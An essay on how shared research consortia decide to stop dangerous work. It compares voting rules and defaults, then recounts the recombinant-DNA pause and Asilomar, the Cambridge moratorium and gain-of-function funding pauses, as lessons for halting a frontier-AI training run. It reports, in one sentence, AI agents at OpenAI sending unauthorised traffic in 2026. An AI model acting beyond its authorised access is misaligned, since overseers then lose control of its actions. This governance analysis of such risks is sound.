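# How multinational research projects decide to stop dangerous work, and what a public frontier-AI consortium would need in order to halt a training run

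## Who can stop a shared research project, and by what kinds of rule

Some research costs more than one country will pay, or needs sites and skills that no country has alone. Several governments or institutions may then fund and govern the project together, as a consortium. Examples include CERN, the particle-physics laboratory near Geneva; ITER, the experimental fusion reactor under construction in southern France; and the International Space Station. Their members set them up to last. *Very Large Research Infrastructures*, a 2023 study by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, observes that such collaborations are difficult to terminate and counts this as a source of stability.

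That is a reasonable way to think about a telescope, but it fits less well where the work itself may be dangerous. Scientists, funders and governments have several times decided that some research was dangerous, such as moving genes between species, making viruses spread more easily, and pouring iron into the ocean to feed plankton. Someone then needed the power to stop the work, and some rule had to determine when that power applied.

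Artificial intelligence now raises the same problem. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day. A developer produces such a model in a training run, a computation that can occupy many thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. During the run, software repeatedly makes small adjustments to the model's weights, the numbers that make it up, to improve its performance on a vast number of examples. Weights can be copied like any other file, and anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the heads of the largest AI companies said that progress was too fast and that none of them could slow down alone. A laboratory that answers to governments might find it easier to halt a run because it doesn't have to compete for sales. Europe may soon have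 such a laboratory. On 2 December 2026 seven countries and the European Commission launched the European Future AI Initiative, which will pool public computing capacity and private investment to create one, according to the Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026). Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* puts the initial funding at over €1 billion and the start of operations in the second quarter of 2027. It also reports that the laboratory is meant to reduce reliance on American and Chinese providers, and governments that join a project to catch up have their own reasons not to stop it.

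### The five parties

Rosenbacke and colleagues ask who inside an AI company can stop a training run, excluding anyone who can only recommend stopping or request a delay. Five parties in a shared research project can meet that standard, though some can stop more of the work than others.

The researchers can refuse to keep working. They need no vote or legal power, so they can act within a day. But their refusal binds only themselves. Their employer can hire other people, and a rival team can carry on.

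The funder can stop paying, and its role in EU-funded research goes further. Under DESCA's *Model Consortium Agreement for Horizon Europe* (2024), a template contract for partners in the EU's main research programme, the partners' general assembly cannot itself suspend or end the project. It can only propose this to the body that awarded the grant. Each funder has less power to stop a project when several share the funding. The Centre for Future Generations' *Building CERN for AI* proposes a European AI laboratory that would cost €30–35 billion over its first three years and get its core funding from the EU, member countries and private partners. Losing one contributor might only slow such a project down.

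The members' representatives sit on the governing council, which makes the main strategic decisions. Unlike a researcher's refusal, a council decision can bind every member. How hard it is to reach such a decision depends on the voting rule.

The host state, the country where the facility stands, can stop a project that is subject to its law. A regulator can withhold a permit or a judge can order a halt, even if every member of the council wants to continue. For example, France's nuclear safety regulator set points in ITER's assembly at which the project needs clearance, as ITER's *Tokamak assembly hold point* explains.

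Finally, a member can withdraw and take its money, staff and equipment. If it supplies a part that nobody else makes, its departure may end the project. Otherwise, the remaining members can divide up its tasks. The DESCA contract has an optional clause for a partner whose government's export controls prevent it from doing its share. Under this clause, the partner is not in breach, and if the problem lasts more than six weeks, the assembly decides who takes over its tasks. A government can therefore pull its own institute out of a project, but the work may continue elsewhere. The OECD study suggests that partners agree at the start on what they will do if one of them leaves, which treaties and contracts set out in an exit clause.

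### Pause, abandonment, moratorium, withdrawal

A pause is a halt that is meant to end on a set date or when a condition is met. Abandonment is a decision to end a line of work with no plan to resume it. A moratorium is an agreement, in a binding text or only by promise, that nobody will do a whole class of work for now. Withdrawal is one member's decision to leave a project, which may continue without that member.

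People use words like "pause" and "moratorium" loosely. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button" that would prevent training runs above agreed thresholds anywhere in the world, which is closer to a moratorium than a pause in one project. A pause becomes an abandonment in practice if nobody can meet the condition for ending it. It also matters whether work restarts automatically when the set period ends or needs someone's permission.

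### Seven members and a borehole

A hypothetical project makes the voting rules easier to compare. Seven countries are drilling into the magma under a volcano. One pays 40 per cent of the cost, another pays 15, four pay 10 each, and the smallest pays 5. Instruments near the borehole record tremors, and the members disagree about what the tremors mean. Three of the 10-per-cent members and the smallest member want to stop drilling. The two biggest payers and the remaining 10-per-cent member want to continue. The four countries that want to stop are a majority of the members but pay only 35 per cent of the cost.

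A decision rule sets how many members, or which ones, must agree before a decision counts. Under unanimity, all seven must vote in favour. Consensus is similar but a little easier to reach, because a country with doubts can let a decision pass by staying silent. InforMEA, a United Nations portal on environmental treaties, defines consensus as adopting a decision without a vote when nobody formally objects, with the chair judging whether the meeting has reached that point.

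Almost all international organisations have voting rules in their charters, yet they often decide without a vote (Lockwood Payton, 2010). Gould (2016) found that more than 40 per cent of a sample of them used consensus in 2012, a share that had risen abruptly since 1990. Consensus works only if members rarely use their power to block. At the World Trade Organization (WTO), members were expected to block a decision only where a vital national interest was at stake, according to Van den Bossche's *In Search of Consensus on WTO Consensus Decision-Making*. When a few members do block, changing the decision rule can change the result. In March 2013 Syria, Iran and North Korea blocked the Arms Trade Treaty at a conference that required consensus. Days later the UN General Assembly put the treaty to a vote and adopted it by 154 to 3, with 23 abstentions (Dipublico, *What is the Meaning of "Consensus"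 in International Decision Making?*).

Majority rules let the council act over a partner's objection. The DESCA contract gives each partner one vote and requires two-thirds of the votes cast. If every country on the volcano project votes, a decision needs five of them, and neither camp has that many.

Under weighted voting, a member's votes depend on its contribution. The largest funder of the volcano project would hold 40 of the 100 votes. If decisions needed a two-thirds majority, the other six members could not pass anything without it, because together they would hold only 60.

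This member can therefore block a decision alone, so it has a veto whether or not the treaty uses the word. Other vetoes are explicit, and some are conditional. A partner under the DESCA contract may veto a decision if it can show that the decision would severely affect its own work, costs, liabilities or other legitimate interests. This seems fair enough for ordinary budget disputes, but in a dispute about danger, the partner with the best claim to a veto may well be the one whose experiment the others want to halt.

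### What happens if nobody wins the vote

None of these rules settles the default outcome, which is what happens to the work if the council reaches no decision. If drilling continues by default, members who are worried need a stop order, a decision that halts the work. If drilling stops by default, members who are confident need a continuation approval, a decision required before the work can enter its next stage. The table keeps the seven countries and their opinions the same and changes only the voting rule and the default.

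| Votes needed for a decision | Drilling continues unless members vote to stop | Drilling stops unless members vote to continue |
|---|---|---|
| All seven members | Continues | Stops |
| Two-thirds, one vote each (5 of 7) | Continues (4 votes to stop) | Stops (3 votes to continue) |
| Simple majority, one vote each (4 of 7) | Stops (4 votes to stop) | Stops (3 votes to continue) |
| Two-thirds, weighted (67 of 100) | Continues (35 votes to stop) | Stops (65 votes to continue) |
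| Simple majority, weighted (51 of 100) | Continues (35 votes to stop) | Continues (65 votes to continue) |

With a simple majority, the default makes no difference here, because one side always has enough votes. If the rule requires more than that, the vote can split so that neither side has enough, and the default then decides whether work continues. Under unanimity, the most extreme case, a single government can keep the drilling going against the wishes of the other six if work continues by default, or halt it if work stops by default. Rocket launches stop by default. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe how the launch team asks every station in turn, and a single "no-go" holds the rocket.

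World trade law shows how much changing a default can do. Before 1995, countries could adopt a ruling in a trade dispute only by consensus, so a dissatisfied party could block it. Under WTO rules, members now adopt a ruling unless there is a consensus against it, so the losing country would need the winner's agreement to block it.

A council can make two kinds of error: letting a dangerous project continue (a missed danger) or halting a safe one (a false stop). A rule that makes one error rarer tends to make the other more common, by an amount that depends on how well the members judge the risk, so stopping by default is not always the right rule. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers this problem for AI chips that would enforce agreed rules on their users. The paper argues that if every approving party can block the chips' operation,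 AI development can happen only with the consent of all major stakeholders, which may be justified given what is at stake. But it also acknowledges that major states would probably not accept being shut out of frontier AI research indefinitely. As a compromise, it proposes that when a chip's current rules expire, the chip falls back to a stricter set that still allows small computations. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that international proposals for controlling AI through chips depend on technical mechanisms that are not yet good enough, so no consortium could rely on this approach today.

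Engineers have an older compromise called the hold point, a stage of a project that nobody may pass until a named authority consents. *Hold Point*, an entry in the lexicon of the drilling trade association IADC, quotes inspection codes under which repair work on pressure vessels and pipes may not continue past such a point until an inspection is done. Canada's nuclear regulator, the CNSC, bars licence holders from passing a hold point without approval from its commission or a designated officer, and a refurbished reactor needs authorisation at each of four steps before it returns to service. A hold point is thus a continuation approval tied to a particular stage. An expiry date ties the approval to a calendar date instead. Rosenbacke and colleagues want every AI agent (a program that acts on standing instructions) to have an expiry date, so that the agent stops unless somebody renews it.

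Under both devices, a project with good hold points can still be badly prepared for a surprise. Work continues by default between hold points, so if the tremors begin then, somebody still has to issue a stop order.

### What to ask of each case

Five questions make the cases comparable. The first is who could stop the work. The answer should name a party with the power to do so, and there is often more than one. The second is what rule applied, including the default outcome and the number of votes required.

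Some decisions about whether to stop have been based on an accident, others on a calculation or a suspicion that nobody could test. The default also determines who has to persuade the others. If work continues until members order a stop, those who are worried must argue that it is dangerous, whereas if work needs approval to continue, those who are confident must argue that it is safe.

Procedure alone can take weeks. Under the DESCA contract, an extraordinary meeting needs seven days' notice. The chair then has ten days to send out draft minutes, and the partners have fifteen more to object to them. The decision is not binding until the minutes are accepted, which takes about a month if everyone uses the time allowed. Even then, a decision to suspend the project is only a proposal to the funder, and a training run might already be over. Recognising the danger can take even longer. According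 to Rosenbacke and colleagues, OpenAI engineers saw some unauthorised traffic from AI agents in May 2026, but the company grasped its wider significance only after an audit in July.

Work that stops in one place may resume a year later under new rules, move to a country that never agreed to stop, or end for good.

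## Recombinant DNA: the scientists' pause of 1974 and the Asilomar conference

In the early 1970s molecular biologists learned to cut DNA out of one organism and join it to the DNA of another, and they called the product recombinant DNA. When it is put into a bacterium, it multiplies along with the bacterium, so a laboratory can grow almost any gene in quantity and study it. In July 1974 eleven American scientists asked colleagues worldwide to put off some of these experiments. The eleven had no power to order a halt, but almost everyone complied for the next seven months.

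Their chairman, the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg, had already postponed an experiment of his own. His group had planned to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, into *Escherichia coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. According to Fredrickson's *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991), Berg's student Janet Mertz described the plan at a workshop in June 1971, and Robert Pollack, a microbiologist who taught there, telephoned Berg to protest. Berg consulted other colleagues, and that autumn he postponed putting the DNA into *E. coli*.

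### A request from people who could not give orders

By June 1973 the technique had become much easier. At a conference in New Hampshire, Herbert Boyer of the University of California described an enzyme that cuts DNA so that the loose ends stick to any other DNA cut the same way. He and Stanley Cohen of Stanford had used it to join two plasmids, small rings of DNA that bacteria can pass to one another. Each plasmid carried resistance to a different antibiotic. Two researchers in the audience asked the chairs, Maxine Singer and Dieter Söll, for a discussion of the hazards. On the last morning, after about half an hour of discussion, the participants voted to ask the US National Academy of Sciences to set up a committee. Singer and Söll conceded in their letter to the Academy that nobody had yet established any hazard (text in Baltimore, *Asilomar*, 2017).

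The Academy turned to Berg, who gathered six colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) on 17 April 1974. They agreed on a statement in a day, and four more scientists later signed it. Berg's committee released it on 18 July, thirteen months after the New Hampshire meeting. Research had continued in the meantime. Fredrickson lists toad genes working in *E. coli* and new plasmids with antibiotic resistance among the year's results.

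The signatories asked scientists to defer two types of experiment:

- making new plasmids that could give bacteria a resistance to antibiotics, or an ability to produce toxins, that their strain did not already have, or that combined resistances not found together in nature;
- joining DNA from tumour-causing or other animal viruses to plasmids or other DNA that copies itself.

The signatories also urged caution in joining animal DNA to bacterial DNA, asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research, to appoint an advisory committee, and called for an international meeting early in 1975. The deferral had no fixed end date and would last until researchers had better evaluated the hazards or found adequate ways to stop the molecules from spreading. The signatories admitted that their concern rested on "judgments of potential rather than demonstrated risk"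 and that colleagues might have to give up worthwhile experiments.

The signatories' own position helped to persuade others. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* notes that Boyer and Cohen both signed, although they had the most to gain from continuing. Grace (2015), in *The Asilomar Conference*, quotes the historian Sheldon Krimsky's remark that the list of signatories reads like a "Who's Who in molecular biology", and adds that the size of the field and the cooperation of funders also seemed to matter. The request was fairly easy to honour because it covered only some experiments and a meeting to review it was only months away. Roy Curtiss of the University of Alabama sent the signatories a 16-page memorandum pledging to stop experiments of the first type that he had already begun.

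Europeans were more suspicious. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* (Cassata and de Chadarevian, 2025) quotes the Zurich biologist Charles Weissmann, who had heard a colleague complain that the Americans had the first interesting results and would now keep others from using the technique. The British bacteriologist Ephraim Anderson thought the signatories had banned his long-standing research, partly because *Nature* had dropped a word from their text.

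Even so, Baltimore knows of no violation except in the Soviet Union. The letter provided for no inspections, so others could have gone undetected. But academic scientists earn credit by publishing, so they had little to gain from an experiment they had to keep secret. A military laboratory would not have had that reason to comply.

### The vote at Asilomar

The international meeting took place from 24 to 27 February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. Berg organised it with Singer, the MIT virologist David Baltimore, Richard Roblin of Harvard and Sydney Brenner of Cambridge, England. *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA* records 155 participants, with 83 from American institutions, 51 from institutions abroad and 21 from the news media. The organisers invited people who were doing or considering recombinant DNA research,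 along with experts on its hazards, but did not seek official representatives of governments or agencies. Reporters could attend if they published nothing until the meeting ended.

The organisers postponed discussion of biological warfare and of altering human genes. Science for the People, a left-wing group of scientists, sent an open letter arguing that molecular biologists could not wisely regulate recombinant DNA research alone and that the moratorium should continue until the public had a say. The conference never formally discussed the letter.

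Three working groups brought proposals. The plasmid group wanted an elaborate classification of experiments, which annoyed many listeners. The virus group thought existing precautions for moderately risky tumour viruses would be enough in most cases. One member, Andrew Lewis of the NIH, disagreed and wrote a minority report saying that experiments with animal viruses should also wait for safer carriers of the DNA. A day later the whole group accepted that such work should have biological as well as physical safeguards.

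James Watson, the co-discoverer of DNA's structure, had signed the 1974 letter but now called for an end to the moratorium without the restrictions the plasmid group wanted. Singer asked him what had changed in six months. On the third evening, lawyers explained how courts might hold scientists liable for accidents, and one suggested that the secretary of labor might have final authority over the rules. In Fredrickson's account, the lawyers' remarks made the participants more determined to settle the matter themselves. The organising committee spent the night writing a provisional statement.

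Discussion began at 8:30 the next morning and had to end by noon. Nobody had set a decision rule. When a participant asked whether they would vote on each paragraph, Berg said he preferred a less formal way of finding consensus. Brenner forced the first show of hands by proposing that work should proceed with safeguards and that "the pause is over". Berg recorded an overwhelming consensus. More polls followed as people argued over details.

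When the lunch bell rang, Berg asked for a show of hands on the whole text. Cohen protested that he could not support a statement without seeing its wording. One participant counted about four hands against. Cohen, Watson and Joshua Lederberg, another Nobel laureate, voted no, and two other scientists, Waclaw Szybalski and Philippe Kourilsky, later said they had too. According to Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech's 1st "Asilomar Moment"* (2015), Watson and Lederberg warned that regulating risks nobody could quantify might bring the police into the laboratory.

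Cohen's complaint was partly justified. The conference had approved a draft statement, but Berg and colleagues, the five organisers, report that they redrafted it after the meeting, using the ballots and later written comments. They also dropped a section that the participants had not discussed.

It was also unclear what would happen if the conference failed. The 1974 letter had no expiry date, so formally the deferral would have stayed in place. But it depended only on reputation and goodwill, and might not have lasted long after an open split. Baltimore had told the participants on the first morning that if they could not agree, there was nobody else to turn to.

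### Containment in place of the ban

The participants still knew little about the hazards. They could lift the moratorium anyway because the 1974 letter also allowed it to end if scientists found ways to stop the molecules from spreading. Brenner promoted biological containment, which meant using bacteria and DNA carriers too weak to survive outside a laboratory. Physical containment, such as sealed cabinets and filtered air, would supplement it.

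The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* said that containment should match the estimated risk as closely as possible. Standards would start high and change as knowledge improved. The table gives the main examples from a draft of the statement. Each level adds to the precautions of the level above it in the table.

| Level of risk | Typical experiments | Precautions added |
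|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Joining DNA from bacteria that normally exchange genes | Laboratory coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection |
| Low | Joining DNA from bacteria that do not normally exchange genes; most DNA from cold-blooded animals | No pipetting by mouth, restricted access, safety cabinets for work that produces aerosols |
| Moderate | Putting animal-virus DNA, or unsorted DNA from mammals and birds, into bacteria | Gloves, filtered drains, air pressure kept low so that air flows inwards, weakened bacteria |
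| High | Work with genes from disease-causing organisms where the harm could be severe | Air locks, showers, treatment of air and waste, rigorously tested weakened bacteria |

Most of the experiments deferred after the 1974 letter could now go ahead. Experiments with animal-virus DNA generally needed moderate containment, and those that spread antibiotic resistance needed moderate or high containment. Toxin genes stayed on the deferred list, and the organisers added DNA from highly pathogenic organisms and very large-scale experiments whose products might harm people, animals or plants.

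### From a promise to a condition of funding

On 28 February, the day after the vote, the new NIH advisory committee met for the first time and adopted the provisional statement as interim rules for laboratories with federal support. Scientists who had been complying voluntarily now had to follow the rules to keep their grants. The NIH issued full guidelines on 23 June 1976, with four levels of physical containment (P1 to P4) and separate grades of biological containment. Companies that took no federal money could legally ignore the guidelines.

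In Britain, a working party under Eric Ashby started work within days of the 1974 letter. Its report of January 1975 judged that containment could control the hazards. A second working party, under Robert Williams, recommended in 1976 that a national board judge experiments case by case. This board, the Genetic Manipulation Advisory Group, included representatives of laboratory staff and the public as well as scientists.

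Elsewhere in Western Europe, governments looked to the European Molecular Biology Organization (EMBO), a private association of leading biologists, for guidance. Its advisory committee first recommended the American guidelines, which it considered as strict as any rules needed to be, and later left each country to choose between the American and British systems. It then pressed for looser rules on both sides of the Atlantic. Cassata and de Chadarevian describe how the committee and a French commission approved a virus experiment in a P3 laboratory when American rules still required P4 for such work. In December 1977 EMBO's executive secretary, John Tooze, argued at NIH hearings for a review of the American rules, and the *New York Times* reported that Europeans were already doing research that Americans could not.

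A joint workshop the next month concluded that cloning viral DNA was no more dangerous than handling the virus itself. The NIH largely adopted its recommendations in December 1978 and suggested that anyone who wanted special precautions should now have to justify them. The evidence supported this change. Scientists had come to agree that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* was safe for cloning, and when EMBO later tested recombinant DNA from a mouse virus, none of it was as infective as the virus's own DNA. But fear of falling behind also pushed regulators towards looser rules, and would have done so whatever the experiments showed.

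### Cambridge imposes its own halt

The NIH guidelines gave towns no say over local laboratories. In 1976 Harvard was planning a P3 laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and some of its biologists objected. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, who had often fought the university, read about the dispute in a local weekly and called hearings. State law let cities act against threats to public health, and the city council decided to use that power.

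Berg (1976) wrote to the council on 2 July to oppose a ban. He argued that the new guidelines were already stricter than the scientific evidence required and asked what "self-appointed vigilante groups" would condemn next. Two years earlier, before there were any guidelines, he had asked for a worldwide halt because of risks he described as potential.

On 7 July the council voted 5–4 for a three-month moratorium. Scheffler's *Asilomar Goes Underground* (2025) describes it as covering all recombinant DNA work in the city. Science for the People's *Current Opinion* (1976) reports that it covered only P3 and P4 experiments, which left research already under way at Harvard and MIT untouched. The second account is probably right, because the group wanted a much wider ban and complained that the moratorium fell short of it.

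The council also asked for a review board. The city manager chose residents who did no recombinant DNA research, including a physician, a clerk and a nun who worked as a nurse. He rejected the idea of filling the board with supporters and opponents of the research plus a few neutral citizens (City of Cambridge, 1976). According to a June 2026 retrospective in Cambridge Day, the board met twice a week for four months and heard both sides like a jury.

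The council extended the halt by three months while they worked. Strike reports in *Council Extends DNA Experiment Ban; Wald, Meselson Debate Gene Research* that the vote was unanimous and that the university scientists had agreed to the delay. In January 1977 the board recommended that P3 research go ahead under the NIH guidelines with extra precautions. Vellucci wanted another 90 days, and the council gave him 30, according to Dalton's *DNA, Eventually*. On 7 February he proposed a complete ban. When that failed, he joined the other eight members in voting for the board's rules, according to Dalton's *City Council Approves DNA Research*.

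The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) made the NIH guidelines binding on every laboratory in the city, whoever funded it. P3 experiments had to use specially weakened bacteria, and the council prohibited experiments that needed stronger containment. Offenders faced a fine of $200 a day, and the health commissioner could close their laboratory.

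This power applied only within the city. Some Harvard biologists borrowed bench space at MIT, at Cold Spring Harbor or farther away until their own laboratory was ready. Barbara Ackermann, the councillor who got the ordinance passed, said that scientists who could not work in their laboratories would work in their basements in the next town.

### Judges in their own case

Baltimore calls Asilomar a landmark in the social responsibility of scientists. Researchers have since called for halts to work on altered flu viruses, in 2012, and more recently on mirror life, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules. Caution had drawbacks for the scientists of 1974, and Baltimore now thinks the guidelines were too strict, because no danger has ever materialised. With hindsight, the moratorium looks unnecessary. Fredrickson objects to using hindsight at all, since nobody in 1975 could have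 known how the experiments would turn out.

Critics have asked why people who wanted to do the research should have decided whether it was safe. *Asilomar Conference on Laboratory Precautions When Conducting Recombinant DNA Research* (Peterson, 2010) describes two camps among politically active scientists of the time. Radicals wanted the public to help choose which research went ahead, while reformists thought scientists should take the lead because they had the expertise. But Norton Zinder, who signed the 1974 letter, recalled that most early researchers in the field had very little training in microbiology and did not know the usual ways to avoid infection. At Asilomar, Anderson asked the plasmid group which of them had handled organisms that cause epidemics, and they admitted they had little experience.

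The Cambridge review board offers a rough test of whether self-interest distorted the scientists' judgement. Its members had no grants at stake, and they reported that they never considered the risk of universities losing money or staff. They still reached almost the same conclusion as the scientists, but with somewhat tighter rules. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biochemist who supported the research, thought the board's precautions for P3 would be safe enough for P4 experiments. The board's broad agreement with the scientists suggests that they had not been reckless. But the board was not a fully independent check, because it started from guidelines that scientists had written, and Science for the People complained that Harvard had chosen the speakers on both sides at the council's hearings.

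Leaving the public out also hurt the scientists. Bob Neer, a Cambridge resident who later helped write rules for companies, told Cambridge Day that people had read the voluntary pause as an admission of guilt. Years of hearings, draft laws and lawsuits followed Asilomar. Yet public involvement did not drive the research away. Scheffler found that Biogen, an early biotechnology company, settled in Cambridge in the early 1980s partly because the city had already debated the issue and its rules were known, whereas neighbouring towns were unpredictable. By 2024 ninety communities in the Boston area had passed their own rules.

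The small size of the field is the hardest part of Asilomar to repeat. In 1975 most of the leading researchers could fit into a converted chapel, and many depended on the same funder. Within a few years, by Scheffler's account, at least 95 per cent of the use of recombinant DNA was by companies, which had no NIH grants to lose. Scientists also could not bind governments by themselves. *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025) discusses Asilomar alongside the Biological Weapons Convention, a treaty between states that came into force a month after the conference and dealt with one of the subjects its organisers had left out. Participants at a fiftieth-anniversary Asilomar conference in 2025 did not produce a joint statement, according to *The Asilomar 2025 conference, a pipe dream* (Bossu, 2025).

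## Gain-of-function research: from a voluntary pause in 2012 to a US funding ban in 2026

A gain of function is a genetic change that gives an organism a new ability or strengthens one it already has. Such changes happen all the time in nature, and biologists also make them deliberately, mostly without danger. The controversy concerns a small group of experiments that could make a virus or bacterium more harmful to people, for instance by helping it spread. Scientists do these experiments to learn which natural mutations to watch for and to get an early start on vaccines. Opponents fear that an accident or theft could cause the kind of pandemic the scientists want to prevent.

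Flu researchers voluntarily paused some gain-of-function research in 2012. The US government stopped funding parts of it in 2014, allowed funding again in 2017, suspended about 40 projects in 2025 and announced a funding ban in July 2026. The 2012 pause, like the one before Asilomar, bound only the researchers who agreed to it. A funder can also restrict researchers who haven't agreed to stop, but only if they want its money.

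### Sixty days that became a year

In 2011 two teams reported that they had altered H5N1, a bird flu virus, so that it passed through the air between ferrets, whose airways resemble those of humans. Ron Fouchier led one at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. The NIH had funded both projects. H5N1 rarely infects people and hardly ever passes between them. But estimates from the early 2000s put the death rate among infected people at about 60 per cent, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025).

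The experiments were already finished, so the first dispute was about publishing the results. In December 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel that advises the US government, recommended that *Science* and *Nature* print the teams' general conclusions but leave out the details that would let others repeat the work. The board had no power over the journals, and the government passed on the board's advice as a request.

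On 20 January 2012, in a letter to both journals, Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 other flu researchers announced a 60-day pause on experiments that would make H5N1 more transmissible between mammals. They wanted to give governments and other scientists time to discuss the risks. The signatories worked in North America, Europe and Asia and were largely the people who did such research, so the pause probably covered most of the field.

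The pause lasted about a year. *Regulating Dangerous Research*, by Yandell, reports that the researchers resumed only in January 2013. The end date they had set committed them to very little, because they could extend the pause without any outside body's agreement whenever the discussion was unfinished.

Participants at a World Health Organization (WHO) meeting in Geneva in February 2012 disagreed with the American board and recommended that the journals eventually publish both papers in full. They reasoned that health workers in countries with outbreaks could use the findings to look out for dangerous mutations, and that nobody had a workable system for sharing the details with only some people. They also supported a longer pause. Both groups had much the same facts, but the American board had to think first about misuse, while most of the participants in Geneva were flu experts.

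At the end of March the American board considered revised versions of the papers and changed its mind. It voted unanimously to support full publication of Kawaoka's paper and by 12 to 6 to support publication of Fouchier's. The revisions made clear, among other things, that Fouchier's ferrets did not die when they caught the virus through the air.

The Dutch government went beyond advice. It told Fouchier that sending his paper to an American journal counted as exporting sensitive technology, so he needed a licence under the European Union's export rules. Fouchier objected but applied, and the government granted the licence in April. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June. A Dutch court upheld the licence requirement in 2013, but an appeal court set that ruling aside in 2015 without deciding whether the export rules applied to such papers. The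 Netherlands could therefore delay a paper on US-funded research, at least for a few weeks, but export law covered only sending the results abroad, after the experiment was over.

When the researchers ended their pause in January 2013, they said that work should restart only in countries whose governments had decided on the conditions. They noted that the United States had not yet done so, either for research at home or for US-funded research abroad. In February the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), the NIH's parent department, issued rules for funding such work, again turning a promise by scientists into a condition of funding. According to *History of Research Oversight Policies*, a page by ASPR, the department's emergency-preparedness office, HHS would now review the risks and benefits of any proposal likely to produce an H5N1 virus that could spread between mammals through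 the air.

### The funding pause of October 2014

In June 2014, staff at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention may have come into contact with live anthrax bacteria that a laboratory had failed to kill. The next month, workers found forgotten vials of smallpox virus in a storeroom on the NIH campus. Neither incident involved gain-of-function research, but both showed that well-funded government laboratories could make serious mistakes. On 17 October, the White House announced a pause in funding for gain-of-function research.

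The pause covered research that scientists could reasonably expect to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful, or more transmissible through the air between mammals. SARS and MERS are severe lung diseases caused by coronaviruses. The government would fund no new projects of this kind, and it asked scientists already doing such research to stop voluntarily, whoever funded it.

For scientists with NIH grants, the pause soon became more than a request. The NIH's infectious-disease institute sent 18 letters to 14 institutions, naming the projects it believed the pause covered. The Congressional Research Service's *Global Pandemics* (2025) reports that the pause initially affected 18 projects and that seven later received exemptions. The figure is 21 in other accounts. The figure of 18 matches the number of letters, so it may omit projects the institute identified later.

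Under the White House's terms, the head of a funding agency could exempt a project that was urgently necessary to protect public health or national security. An exemption did not need the agreement of the biosecurity board or any other outside body. A quick exemption makes sense during an outbreak if the experiment might help to find a treatment, but the official deciding whether a project was too dangerous to continue ran the agency that had chosen to fund it. According to the Congressional Research Service's figures, more than a third of the original projects went ahead through these exemptions.

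Laboratories did not always lose their grants because of the pause. ASPR's *Research Reviews* describes two flu projects for which the NIH had set money aside under special conditions. When the pause came, the agency redirected the money to other experiments under the same awards. One advantage of stopping work through funding conditions is that a funder can remove one experiment and keep the staff and equipment together.

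The government set no end date for the pause. Instead, the biosecurity board would study the risks and benefits and recommend a policy. The board commissioned an assessment of about 1,000 pages and an ethics paper, and the National Academies held two public meetings, according to *Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance*, from the news service of CIDRAP, an infectious-disease research centre at the University of Minnesota. The board finished its recommendations in mid-2016, the White House turned them into guidance in January 2017, and HHS adopted its own version that December, when the pause ended after three years and two months.

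It is unclear how much the long assessment could prove. The Congressional Research Service notes that nobody collects all reports of laboratory accidents in one place, and that some accidents never become known outside the institution where they happen. Some researchers therefore doubt that anyone can calculate whether the benefits of this research outweigh its risks. Others reply that people in many fields assess risks with incomplete data. Both points seem right to me about a funder's decision, which has to rest on the numbers and on a judgement about how much uncertainty to accept.

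Under the terms for lifting the pause, a department could resume funding only once it had a review process that met the White House guidance. HHS was the only department to create one, so the pause formally never ended at the others, although none of them had reported funding research of this kind.

### The review process that replaced the pause

The 2017 framework added a second review to the NIH's ordinary procedure for awarding grants. It worked in five steps:

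1. Expert reviewers judged whether the proposal was good science.
2. The funding agency decided whether the project was likely to create, transfer or use an "enhanced potential pandemic pathogen", meaning a germ that could cause a pandemic and that scientists had made more transmissible or more harmful.
3. If so, the agency sent the proposal to HHS with an analysis of its risks and benefits and a plan for limiting the risks.
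4. A group of experts from several fields judged it against eight criteria and recommended whether to fund it, with changes if necessary.
5. The funding agency made the decision and wrote any conditions into the award.

The criteria required sound science and a pathogen that could credibly cause a future human pandemic. The benefits had to justify the risks, and no safer method could be available that would answer the same question equally well. The laboratory had to be able to work safely and respond to accidents, and the scientists had to plan to communicate their results responsibly. The type of funding had to allow continued oversight, and the research had to be ethically justifiable.

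For projects that reached it, the second review was a hold point before the money arrived.

Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist then at Harvard who had long argued for stricter controls, told CIDRAP that the framework was a small step forward. But he saw a loophole in the rule about safer alternatives. If a scientist asks whether a particular strain can evolve to spread between ferrets, he argued, only the dangerous experiment can answer with certainty, so the proposal will always pass that rule. Lipsitch thought such questions were not very useful, because every strain in nature is different. Tom Inglesby of Johns Hopkins University objected that the framework exempted surveillance work, and said he would have liked to see the framework working before the pause ended. Michael Osterholm, who had served on the biosecurity board during the H5N1 dispute, was still worried about publication, which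 the framework left vague.

Kawaoka said his team would now propose experiments that the pause had prevented. During the pause, the team had studied part of the same question without live virus. The pause had therefore pushed at least one laboratory towards a safer method, though Kawaoka evidently did not consider that method a full substitute for the experiments.

HHS reviewed only four projects under the framework. *Research Reviews* gives these outcomes:

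| Year of referral | Project | Finding | What the NIH did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Airborne transmission of H7N9 bird flu | Acceptable with changes | Released the money in 2019 |
| 2018 | Transmissibility of bird flu viruses in mammals | Acceptable with changes | Released the money in 2019; support ended in August 2020 |
| 2019 | A network of flu research centres | Risky part not acceptable as proposed | Funded only the rest |
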